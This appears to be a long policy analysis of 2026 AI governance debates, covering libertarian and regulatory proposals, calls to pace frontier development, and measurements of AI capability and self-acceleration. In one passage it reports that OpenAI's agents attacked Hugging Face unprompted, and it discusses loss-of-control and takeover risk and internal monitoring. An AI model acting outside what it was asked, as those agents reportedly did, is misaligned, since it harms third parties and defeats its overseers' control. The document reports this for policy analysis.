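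The episode clearly shows how quickly a voluntary scheme can come to be backed by a threat. Whether it supports relying on existing law is less clear, because the government used an old statute, written for other purposes, with few limits that anyone could point to. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, call the accumulation of such workarounds "regulatory debt" and want a new expert agency instead. Frazier and Londoño, who write for a libertarian think tank, don't go that far, but both now want Congress to pass a statute on frontier AI. Their main reason is to restrain the government, which is close to Ball's own reason. Londoño wants the statute to cover only significant risks.

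### Stout's reply to Ball

Kristian Stout, of the International Center for Law and Economics, answered Ball a month before the Anthropic order. In *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, Stout (2026) agrees with Ball that broad regulation in advance is a mistake and that the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons are hard to dismiss. He accepts Ball's point that legal categories no longer match what AI can do. "Surveillance", for example, is a poor description of software analysing commercially available data about millions of people at once. He also shares Ball's worry about the state's leverage over private companies.

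Stout does not support licensed private auditors. He sees some appeal in them because they draw on expertise outside the state, and he notes that in simulations verification seems to make companies deal with underlying problems. But the auditors would need licences, access to company secrets, and the power to demand information and withdraw certificates. Stout concludes that the scheme would keep state oversight and run it through new intermediaries. The companies would also pay their own auditors, as securities issuers paid the credit-rating agencies.

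His best objection is that if the law can't yet describe dangerous capabilities accurately, an auditor has no accurate standard to check against, and the problem has only moved from the legislature to the auditor. Ball would answer that private regulators can revise their standards faster than Congress can. They probably can, but somebody must still decide whether the revised standards are any good, and in Ball's plan a government commission does that.

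Stout would place controls on access to dangerous capabilities. Providers could watch for unusual patterns of use, and customers who wanted the most sensitive functions might have to prove their identity, as they do at a bank. He would add clear rules against particular kinds of misuse and then let companies compete. He expects most protection to come from defensive AI spread across many companies and eventually households, and he fears that a few licensed auditors would slow its spread.

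This is more precise than auditing a whole system, but it has some of the same difficulties. Someone must still define which capabilities are sensitive enough to require an identity check. It might also need a new law, since R Street points out that the existing identity rules come from the Bank Secrecy Act and don't apply to AI companies. And the check works only if users have to go through a provider, which people running a model on their own computer don't. A government that took Stout's approach seriously would eventually have to either leave open models unchecked or restrict them.

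*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers as companies. Stout's criticism of system-level audits applies only partly to this proposal, because a company's security against theft, for example, isn't a feature of any one model or use.

### Do libertarians deny the risk?

Ball says libertarians mostly deny catastrophic risk, and thinks denial "buys you a little time" at best before the state steps in.

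*The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) treated much of the alarm about AI as a panic over new technology. In August 2026, Townhall's *AI Regulation Has a Fundamental Problem* endorsed the view of Mani Basharzad, of the Institute of Economic Affairs in London, that the evidence for AI's threats is surprisingly thin and that "we should do nothing about AI". The article appeared four months after Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public.

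Other apparent examples are about a different risk, human extinction. In *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, Chilson (2026) reviews a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superhuman AI would kill everyone. He calls this an extraordinary claim that lacks extraordinary evidence. Ball doesn't believe the claim either. In *Rules for Robots*, Broughel warns against "Pascal's mugging", which means letting a tiny chance of an enormous loss outweigh everything else. That is a reasonable worry about speculative extinction scenarios, but an attack using skills that a model has already shown is not so remote.

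Several libertarians accept the danger and still reject new controls on developers. Thierer wrote in 2023 that governments should work together against malicious uses of AI, so the technopanic paper doesn't represent his whole view. Stout also belongs in this group. *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us*, in the libertarian magazine Reason, takes mass surveillance and autonomous weapons seriously, but argues that regulation would be dangerous and that developers should build respect for liberty into their models. That proposal is in tension with the article's claim that nobody can trust Amodei or OpenAI's Sam Altman to protect people's freedom indefinitely, since it relies on their companies to build in that respect.

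Writers who changed position after spring 2026 are harder to find. The clearest case is David Sacks, who accepted that companies could not release models like Mythos to everyone at once. He is more a technology investor than a libertarian theorist, and his view of the risk changed more than his view of regulation, since by August he was accusing Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI" (DMVs are the offices that issue driving licences). In *AI needs a report card, not a Washington permission slip* (2026), Pethokoukis conceded that Mythos had changed the political debate but not "the right answer". Thierer hasn't visibly changed position. In September, in R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), he and Nicholas Thielman attacked a bill to ban superintelligence, much as he had attacked bans in 2023.

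Frazier has worked with Ball on a voluntary "kick the tires" scheme for testing models, which Lawfare discussed after Mythos. But his demand for legislation followed the government's treatment of Anthropic, and it doesn't show that he came to fear AI more. The economists Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok signed an open letter, "We Must Act Now". Townhall describes it as mainly about AI's growing power and economic effects, so their signatures don't show that they changed their views on catastrophic misuse.

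Ball's charge is therefore too broad. He has a better complaint against the people who accept the risk, since most of them propose little that would reduce it before an attack. Stout's access checks are the main exception. Ball was right about the timing, though. The White House had its own review of frontier models within two months of the Mythos announcement, despite denials of the risk and a clause against licensing.

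### Three separate disagreements

Arguments between libertarians and AGI-aware conservatives often combine a forecast about AI, a claim about markets, and a claim about government. People can agree on one and disagree on the others.

Whether AGI is near matters most in the dispute with Hammond. Pethokoukis says governments can treat AI companies more or less normally if super-advanced AI isn't coming soon, and cites a survey in which five out of six AI technologists thought it wasn't. If those technologists are right, the overwhelmed courts and drug regulators Hammond describes are a distant problem, and there is little reason to rebuild the state around AI. Ball's exception for catastrophic misuse would still apply, because it requires only a model that is very good at something dangerous. Stout's argument doesn't depend on when AGI arrives either.

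Ball disagrees with libertarians mainly about whether markets and courts can put a price on catastrophe. Neither Chilson's reliance on general tort law nor Stout's rules on misuse addresses Ball's point that a company can't pay more than it has. Another of Ball's readers suggested that investors and insurers would offer better terms to laboratories they thought safe. That should help with ordinary accidents, but the reader didn't claim it would work for catastrophic harms. For those, a libertarian has to argue that the chance is too small to matter or that the government's remedy would be worse. Thierer has mostly argued the latter. Hammond agrees with Ball on testing frontier models, but his reason is that their security is the state's business, and he is less interested in how much a court could collect.

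Ball is closer to the libertarians than he sounds on whether a small regulator stays small, because his own argument about lock-in implies that it won't. But he thinks the state will intervene whether or not anyone asks it to, so the only choice is between limits written in advance and no limits. The Anthropic order can support either side. The state did intervene, as Ball expected, but it also ignored a limit written into an executive order ten days earlier. An executive order is a weak limit, however, and a statute that a court could enforce has not yet been tested in the same way.

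Hammond also worries that government is too big, but he worries at least as much that it is incapable. Thierer cites the government's 434 departments as evidence that America already has plenty of capacity to govern AI. Hammond points to an export bureau in that same government that uses Google searches to track smugglers. If he is right, many of the existing laws that libertarians rely on will go unenforced when AI makes them easier to break.

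## The case for slowing, licensing or banning frontier AI development

Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, thinks that even perfectly enforced laws against misuse would come too late for the most powerful AI. In October 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Ball disliked the statement and argued with Tegmark about it in Shapira's podcast debate *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*.

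Tegmark agrees with Ball that rules should usually follow experience. People drove cars before anyone required seat belts, and they used fire long before there were fire codes. But he thinks this works only while society can survive its mistakes, which is why the law bars people from buying hydrogen bombs instead of only making them liable for the damage. He puts superintelligence in the same class as the bomb, but considers protein-folding software and self-driving cars far less dangerous and wants companies to build them as fast as they can.

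### An FDA for AI

Ball's first objection was that a ban has to define what it bans. He expects that by about 2030 a system will have solved most of the outstanding problems in mathematics and will write code and reason about law better than anyone, without threatening to take over. A ban might easily cover that system. He thought legislators would in practice allow GPT-6 and ban GPT-7 because GPT-7 sounded too frightening. Researchers would then have to build much of the banned system to learn whether it was safe, so the government would license one group to build it, giving that group a monopoly.

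Tegmark answered that the law doesn't need to mention superintelligence. Legislators would list the harms they refuse to accept, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons or overthrowing the government. Before releasing a system, the developer would have to give independent experts quantitative evidence that the risk was small enough. He models this on the rules for nuclear reactors. By his account, a company must calculate that a meltdown will happen less than once in 10,000 years before it starts building, but it can choose any design that meets the target. He also thinks such a rule would change what companies spend money on. He estimates that leading AI companies spend about 1 per cent of their budgets on safety, far less than drug companies, which can't sell a product until it passes.

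This deals with the problem of definition but changes the proposal. An approval agency judges one product on the evidence, whereas the statement would keep the whole field closed until scientists and the public broadly agreed to open it. Ball noticed the change and remarked at the end that Tegmark had hardly defended the ban. Tegmark said the statement was deliberately vague, and compared it to the campaign against child pornography, in which campaigners first established that people wanted a law and drafters then worked out what counted as a child.

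Ball also doubted that anyone could supply the evidence. Aviation regulators check that a plane's turbine blades have the right chemistry and that the company making them manages its risks properly, rather than asking the manufacturer to prove that the plane will never crash. A general-purpose model has no obvious equivalent parts to check. This is a serious problem for the reactor comparison too, since engineers can estimate the chance of a meltdown from the failure rates of pumps and valves. Tegmark himself says most scientists have no idea how to control something much smarter than people. If so, no developer could pass his test for superintelligence, and the approval agency would in effect impose the ban.

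Ball's other main worry was what the agency would become. He imagined the nine Supreme Court justices voting on whether each new frontier model was likely to take over the world. He wouldn't support such a law, but he wouldn't fear the result, because he expected all nine to vote that something like GPT-7 was not. He thought a panel that included union representatives and other interested groups, and that could also consider job losses, might block the same model. Tegmark replied that he would be very happy to start by requiring only that companies make a good quantitative case that a model won't overthrow the US government. Ball said he was open to asking laboratories for guarantees about their test results, depending on the details.

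He also had a "sneaking suspicion" that no leading company would release a model that seemed able to overthrow the government. Tegmark answered with the example of thalidomide, a morning sickness drug whose makers had not known it would cause severe birth defects. He claimed that it affected more than 100,000 American babies, which is far too high. The usual estimate is about 10,000 children worldwide. Most were outside the United States, where the Food and Drug Administration had refused to approve the drug, a fact that supports Tegmark's argument better than his own version does.

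Ball conceded that lawsuits can't deal with the largest disasters, and proposed checks at physical chokepoints instead. Companies that make DNA to order, for example, can screen orders for dangerous sequences, whichever model helped the customer design them. This is a good answer for biological weapons. Software attacks have no comparable chokepoint, and within months Ball accepted a limited form of approval before release in his test for models like Mythos.

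The two remained far apart on the danger. Ball put the chance of an AI takeover that kills huge numbers of people at about 0.01 per cent, while Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90 per cent without an FDA-like regulator for AI. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, Ball later wrote that he had made up his figure on the spot because he doesn't consider the concept serious. Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, signed the prohibition statement but dislikes the idea of an FDA-like regulator, though he "might hold my nose" and accept one. He thought the popularity of the FDA analogy supported Ball's point that the statement would be hard to turn into good policy.

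### The calls to pace development

In 2026 people inside the AI companies, starting with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, began to ask for something between approval and a ban. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026), published in June, he explained that he had previously asked only for transparency because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so detailed laws would probably have missed them. Ball makes almost exactly the same argument. Amodei thought Mythos had ended that uncertainty, and he now wanted frontier models to face compulsory tests and audits, as aircraft do, and the government to have the power to block or reverse a release. In *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Axios judged that his ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

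The plan that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay is milder than the comparison with aircraft suggests. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. These developers would test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. An outside evaluator would review the results. Anthropic offers lawmakers options for the power to block models. Under one, an agency could act only if a developer skipped a required step, if the evaluation was inadequate, or if the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. Officials could not substitute their own opinion, and they might have to go to court.

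Two days after the essay appeared, the Commerce Department sent the order that made Anthropic shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's plan would probably have prevented the order, because it requires officials to treat equally capable models alike and gives developers a quick appeal to a judge. Ball also fears arbitrary power, but he and Anthropic disagree about what a company should get for complying. The private overseers he proposes would offer complying companies protection from some lawsuits. Anthropic's plan offers no legal protection, and it suggests assigning evaluators at random in high-stakes cases so that developers can't choose a lenient one.

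OpenAI published its plan eight days before Anthropic's. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, found that OpenAI's plan described preemption of state laws in far more detail than the tests, thresholds and assessors that the rest of the plan depended on.

In late July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They argued that nobody could at present, even if everyone wanted to, because each company and country is afraid of falling behind.

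Amodei called for a slowdown in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023 because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. Trying to learn about dangerous models from the weak ones available then would, in his view, have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

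Amodei (2026) added proposals for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November, but still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

| Call | What companies would do | What governments would do |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, June | Test for four catastrophic risks, hire outside evaluators and publish the results | Make this compulsory and block or reverse unsafe releases |
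| Employees' letter, July | Nothing specific | Support international work on tools for pacing |
| Amodei, September | Give outside evaluators access like an employee's, and agree on safety standards and limits on speed | Require evaluators at every frontier company, help companies to coordinate lawfully and negotiate with authoritarian states |
| Amodei, November | Assess risks before training or using a model internally, and possibly wait 60–90 days before using it to build its successor | Block training or use when a model's abilities outrun its safeguards |

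Invented figures can illustrate the effect of the waiting period. Suppose a company takes 180 days to build each generation of its models, or about two generations a year, and AI then cuts the time to 30 days. Without a wait, it could produce 12 generations a year. If each new model had to wait 60 to 90 days before helping to build the next, the company would manage three or four. The rule would restrain a runaway acceleration but still let progress go much faster than before. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, objects in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* that nothing in the plan would stop AI progress from "dramatically accelerating". According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Anthropic itself plans to try a wait of only 14 days, which would allow about eight generations a year in the same example. It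 has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

Others doubt that Anthropic means it. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, praised the essay on social media but wrote that the only federal bill Anthropic had backed attempted none of the sensible things the essay describes. According to Common Dreams, that bill would have limited the government's power to block dangerous models. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that risk reports and audits are worth requiring, but that a determined company could easily game them.

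Critics on the right complain that Amodei has raised false alarms before. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) recalls that in 2019, when he was research director at OpenAI, the company held back the full version of GPT-2 for fear of fake news and spam, and that GPT-2 now looks primitive. This is a fair reason to ask for evidence, but Mythos had already found the software flaws when Anthropic restricted it, whereas the warnings about GPT-2 were predictions.

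Hammond and the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) don't appear to have published a reply to the letter or to Amodei's essays. Their colleague Dillingham has argued against a pause, which Amodei also opposes. Ball joined OpenAI the month the letter appeared. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Sam Altman agreeing with Amodei that "we need to pace the frontier". None of this shows what Ball thinks. He had told Tegmark that every general-purpose technology improves itself, since people use iron to make better iron and computers to make better computers, and that no such loop has ever run away. Tegmark answered that a person had always been in the loop, and Amodei's waiting period is meant to keep one there.

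Hammond and Amodei do agree about China. In November Amodei asked Congress to pass the MATCH, AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security Acts, the same three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment that Hammond had backed in August. But Amodei wants a bigger American lead partly so that American companies can go more slowly, and Hammond's letter did not propose using the lead that way.

Competition with China is also the usual objection to slowing American AI development. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, reply that American restraint would slow Chinese companies too, because they would have weaker American models to copy and worse algorithms to steal. That seems right for companies that depend on copying, though the effect would shrink as Chinese researchers came to rely more on their own work.

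### Keeping the option open

The Institute for Progress, a think tank that works on innovation policy, is closer to Hammond and Ball. Its researchers accept that AI is automating AI research but are unsure how much this will speed up progress, or whether pacing would do more good than harm. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, therefore look for steps that would be worth taking even if the danger never arrives. Each step must have few downsides, target only work that could do serious and irreversible harm, and avoid slowing the spread of existing AI. It must also not penalise cautious laboratories or create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse, a concern Ball shares.

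Their recommendations fall into seven areas, most of which overlap with positions that Hammond, Ball or FAI already hold.

| Area | What the Institute for Progress wants | Where Hammond, Ball or FAI stand |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | More public and official knowledge of automated AI research | Ball supports disclosure and would cover models used only inside a company |
| State capacity | A government better able to understand and respond to it | Hammond's central demand |
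| Risk management | A strategy that speeds up defensive and commercial uses | Ball wanted defenders to get models like Mythos first |
| Verification | Technology that lets rivals check each other's compliance | Hammond backs chip location checks, but to enforce export controls |
| Resilience | Technology that helps society withstand disruption | Ball supports DNA screening and provably secure software |
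| China | A longer American lead | Hammond and Ball both want tighter controls on chipmaking equipment |
| Diplomacy | The option of international cooperation | FAI welcomed the hotline with China |

The agreement does not extend to the purpose of the preparation. Fist and colleagues would have the government define thresholds at which automated research becomes severely risky. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. Ball and Hammond have not endorsed anything like this. Ball's case against early rules applies to the thresholds, since the government would have to write them before knowing how automated research works. A threshold prepared as a precaution could also become the default rule. However, if officials prepare nothing, they may respond to a crisis with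 whatever old statute is available, as they did with Fable 5.

The name of Winter and Bullock's proposal, "Radical Optionality", describes this middle ground well. It appeals to someone like Ball because the government can keep an option open without committing to use it. But an option to slow AI down is worth having only if the government should use it in some circumstances, and Ball has described such circumstances only for particular dangerous skills. Amodei, by contrast, now favors going further. In June he wrote that measures to preserve optionality, such as transparency laws and export controls, were "not enough".

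### Work, faith and human dignity

Some conservatives want to restrain AI for economic or religious reasons that have little to do with accidents or attacks. Steve Bannon, President Trump's former strategist, signed the prohibition statement, as did Senator Bernie Sanders. In the debate, Tegmark said both feared AI would make workers economically useless and leave them dependent on handouts. He said conservatives object to a universal basic income as socialism, while Sanders and others on the left object to relying on payments from companies because this would give a tiny group in San Francisco enormous power. Faith leaders signed because they thought superintelligence would damage human dignity, and some asked why they should help atheists build a new god when they already had one. This is Tegmark's summary of other people's motives, and as an organiser of the statement he had reason to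 stress how broad its support was.

Conservative writers also worry about jobs. Ball mentioned a post by the commentator Matt Walsh, who expected AI to destroy 5 million jobs over ten years. Ball found this extremely optimistic, because the American economy creates and destroys millions of jobs every year. His answer is reasonable about the total number of jobs, but it misses part of what populists care about, because a new job in another city may not replace what a man loses along with the trade his father taught him.

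A populist can turn Ball's Oakeshottian preference for the familiar against AI companies, since Ball himself forecasts that AI will upset the labour market and perhaps the nation-state. This objection should trouble Ball more than it seems to. Ball can answer that a law restraining AI would need a large new bureaucracy, which would also be unfamiliar. But a traditionalist who expects upheaval either way could still prefer a new agency to the loss of his way of life.

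Bannon's reasons also strengthen Ball's objection to an FDA for AI. A perfectly controllable system that did everyone's job would pass Tegmark's safety test, but someone who opposes AI to protect human work would still find it intolerable. Once an approval agency existed, many of the people who had campaigned for it would want it to reject that system. Tegmark's proposal to begin with one narrow requirement would limit the agency at first, but his allies would have strong reasons to add others.

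The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would suit the possible alliance of populist Republicans and progressive Democrats that Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation described in November 2026. It would pause advanced AI development until Congress passes comprehensive rules and would ban superintelligence permanently. The permanent ban goes further than Tegmark's statement, which would lift the prohibition if its two conditions were met.

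The alliance probably lacks the votes for a pause. Democrats take over both chambers in January, but Republicans have mostly followed Trump in resisting regulation (Stanton 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). If he vetoed a pause, Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him. That would take many Republican votes, and Bannon is not a member of Congress. Even Doug Fiefia's much milder bill failed in Utah after the White House opposed it. The two wings would also have to agree on how to support people who had already lost jobs to AI, and Bannon's side rejects the basic income that many on the left would offer them.

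## How fast AI is changing economies and institutions

Whether to slow AI down, or rebuild the government for it, depends largely on how fast AI changes life outside the laboratories. Hammond expects courts and regulators to fall behind within years. Ball expects machines smarter than people within about a decade, but thinks physical experiments and cautious officials will delay many of their effects. Many supporters of a slowdown fear that AI will soon automate AI research, which could speed up everything else. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the big economic and social changes will take decades.

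These forecasts conflict less than they appear to because they concern different things. A model can pass difficult tests years before most companies find a use for it. Fast progress in the laboratory is therefore only weak evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor, and slow economic growth is only weak evidence against Hammond.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep control of, and they reject the picture of it as a separate, superintelligent species. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word doesn't mean unimportant.

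They distinguish invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns these into products, adoption is the decision to use one, and diffusion is the spread of that use through the economy. For example, a laboratory might take a few months to train a model that reads medical scans. A company then has to connect it to hospital records, and hospitals have to decide who checks its answers and who is responsible for a missed tumour. A better model speeds up the first step but may do little to speed up the others.

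As Hammond points out, AI can fit into an existing process, and it can also write some of the software that connects it to a hospital's records. This might well shorten the time innovation takes, but it doesn't settle who is responsible for a missed tumour.

In his essay *2023*, Ball argues that no general-purpose technology is "normal", because each transforms human affairs in its own way, and that AI will probably matter more than most earlier ones. He writes that he believes Narayanan and Kapoor "would largely agree" with this assessment, though some readers have taken him to be agreeing with them. All three reject the idea that a single system could change the world as soon as it exists, before people could influence the result. But Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence incoherent as people usually describe it, while Ball expects a version of it.

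Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient, and they think drastic measures against superintelligence would do harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Ball can accept nearly all of this without accepting their timetable.

### Measures of capability

The best-known measure comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. It gives them tasks, mostly in software, and measures or estimates how long each would take a skilled person. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length, in human working time, of the tasks it completes half the time. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

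The 12-hour estimate had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few remaining tasks could show the limit of its ability. In January METR (2026) had increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which is still few. Two months later METR (2026) explained that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered recent models' estimated time horizons by up to 20 per cent.

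METR published a new version with much longer tasks on 20 November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the best models now manage tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, as Faisal credits them to The Information, and METR estimated most of the human times for the new tasks.

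Even so, progress has been faster than at least one careful forecaster expected. In January, Ajeya Cotra's median guess for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, and she gave a one in five chance of more than about 40. By March, she thought this forecast was much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The result, a working week of about 40 hours, is near the top of her range, though METR has changed the tasks since she made the forecast.

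The horizon will grow from a working week to a working year by about mid-2028 if it doubles every 3.6 months, but not until early 2030 if it doubles every seven months, the rate Fist and colleagues give for software development.

A long horizon on these tasks may also be weak evidence of ability at ordinary work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin complains that the original tasks were scored automatically, involved no other people or agents and rarely penalized mistakes. He also thinks METR timed too few people and that they were too similar to its own staff. METR acknowledged most of the differences between its tasks and real ones.

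METR tested some of this in its November update. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff did not consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving at this kind of task too. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". There are too few of these tasks to extrapolate a trend.

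### Is AI speeding up its own development?

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines results on many tests into one score. Researchers can use it to compare models that were given different tests, but a point on the scale doesn't represent any particular amount of work. The investor and author Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports a rule of thumb that a five-point rise corresponds to a doubling of METR's horizon at 80 per cent success.

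Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, and in the autumn METR spent 11 weeks examining it and other internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, and attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. If the causes simply add up, Anthropic without AI's help would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

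The estimate could easily be wrong. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warnings that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Both would make the acceleration look larger than it is. The result also depends on models that Anthropic hasn't released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi accepts that someone looking only at public models could argue that the rate had not changed, apart from a jump at Mythos. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but spending also pays for staff and experiments.

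Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions. He said that publishing what drives the speedup would give others a roadmap for going faster. That is a real danger, but Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, so it stood to benefit from a report that its technology is accelerating.

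Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic plans, under its own rules, to have stronger security and internal monitoring by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one. In August the company said it had not reached that point, and METR's best estimate for October puts it almost exactly at that point.

### Real tasks at AI companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete tasks from its researchers on their own. The estimated share for two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October, and for four-to-eight-hour tasks it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success varied with the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

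Naam uses OpenAI's data to argue that the famous charts are badly misleading. He estimates that the longest task an agent can complete with an 80 per cent success rate is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous requests and broken tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Projections from METR's chart were 33 times as long for OpenAI, at nearly nine hours, and 41 times as long for Google.

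Some of this difference comes from whose time is measured. METR bases its figures on a generally skilled programmer, and has estimated that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. OpenAI presumably bases its estimates on its own researchers, who are specialists. If they were ten times faster, the gap at OpenAI would shrink from a factor of 33 to about 3.

But Faisal reports Naam's finding that the gap has roughly tripled since June, and a fixed difference in measurement can't explain that growth. This is a short series from one company, but it suggests that agents are becoming reliable at real work more slowly than they are improving on tests. For a company deciding whether to let an agent work unsupervised, 80 per cent success is more relevant than 50 per cent, and for many jobs it is still far too low.

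The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which AI models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, which volunteers had already cut from 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that people spent about $2,500 of labour on each further 1 per cent gain. Six AI models could each spend up to $10,000 per run. The best two achieved gains of about 1 and 1.5 per cent, and two older ones made no real progress. Models cost less than people only on small budgets, of $3,300 at most, so they are some way from replacing a research team.

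### From faster work to more output

Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's. It is still useful to ask how this figure and the doubling of progress could both be true.

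Let *f* be the share of the old work that AI speeds up and *k* the factor by which it does so. The total speed is then

1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*k*)

With *k* = 12, total speed doubles if *f* is about 55 per cent. Even if AI did that 55 per cent instantly, total speed would rise only to 2.2 times the original, because people would still do the other 45 per cent at the old pace. A much larger speedup requires AI to take over more kinds of work. For the same reason, if testing, approval and finding customers take as long as before, a programmer can write several times as much code while the company releases only a little more software.

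The formula supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view for now, but it could later count against it. If AI comes to do 95 per cent of the work at the same twelvefold speed, the whole job will go nearly eight times as fast as it originally did. Progress could look slow for years and then become very fast as the last human steps disappear.

Adoption figures need similar care. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, at list prices, 62 per cent more than in September. AI should be easier to adopt there than almost anywhere else, because the staff understand it and much of their work is code. Their usage shows how much they value AI, but it doesn't measure how much more they produce with it.

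The Census Bureau regularly asks American firms whether they use AI. A firm where one person drafts emails with a chatbot can answer yes, and so can one that has automated its accounts department. A rising share of yes answers is therefore consistent with forecasts of both fast and slow economic change. Measures of finished work, such as software that people download, better distinguish between these forecasts.

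Employment figures can also mislead. Companies may hire fewer young programmers because AI does the work, or because they hired too many a few years earlier. Comparing jobs that AI can do with other jobs at the same firms rules out some causes other than AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend a growing share of their working time controlling AI, so steady employment with very different daily tasks would fit their view. A lasting fall in employment across many occupations exposed to AI would be harder for them to explain.

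### Pressure on courts and agencies

Hammond's argument about institutions doesn't depend on AI transforming the economy. A tenant can have a chatbot write a complaint without new equipment or a reorganised office, but the court that receives it may need new rules, software and money. If organisations adopt AI as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, while individuals can use it immediately, the court falls further behind. Slow adoption in government makes what Hammond, in his Forethought interview, calls denial-of-service attacks more likely to succeed.

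Reports of AI-written filings and comments are consistent with Hammond's mechanism, but they don't show how much of the increase AI caused. Filings also rise when more people lose their jobs or a new law allows another kind of claim. Hammond's mechanism implies, more specifically, that submissions should rise most where writing the document used to take most of the effort.

If AI increases submissions by making writing easier, public comments on proposed rules should increase a lot, because they are free to submit. Benefit appeals should increase too, particularly among people without a lawyer. Patent applications should rise less, because applicants still pay official fees and need something to patent. If patent applications and comments rose equally, easier writing would be a poor explanation. Job applications should increase most of all, but employers can ignore most of them or hire through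 personal contacts, while courts have to decide every valid case.

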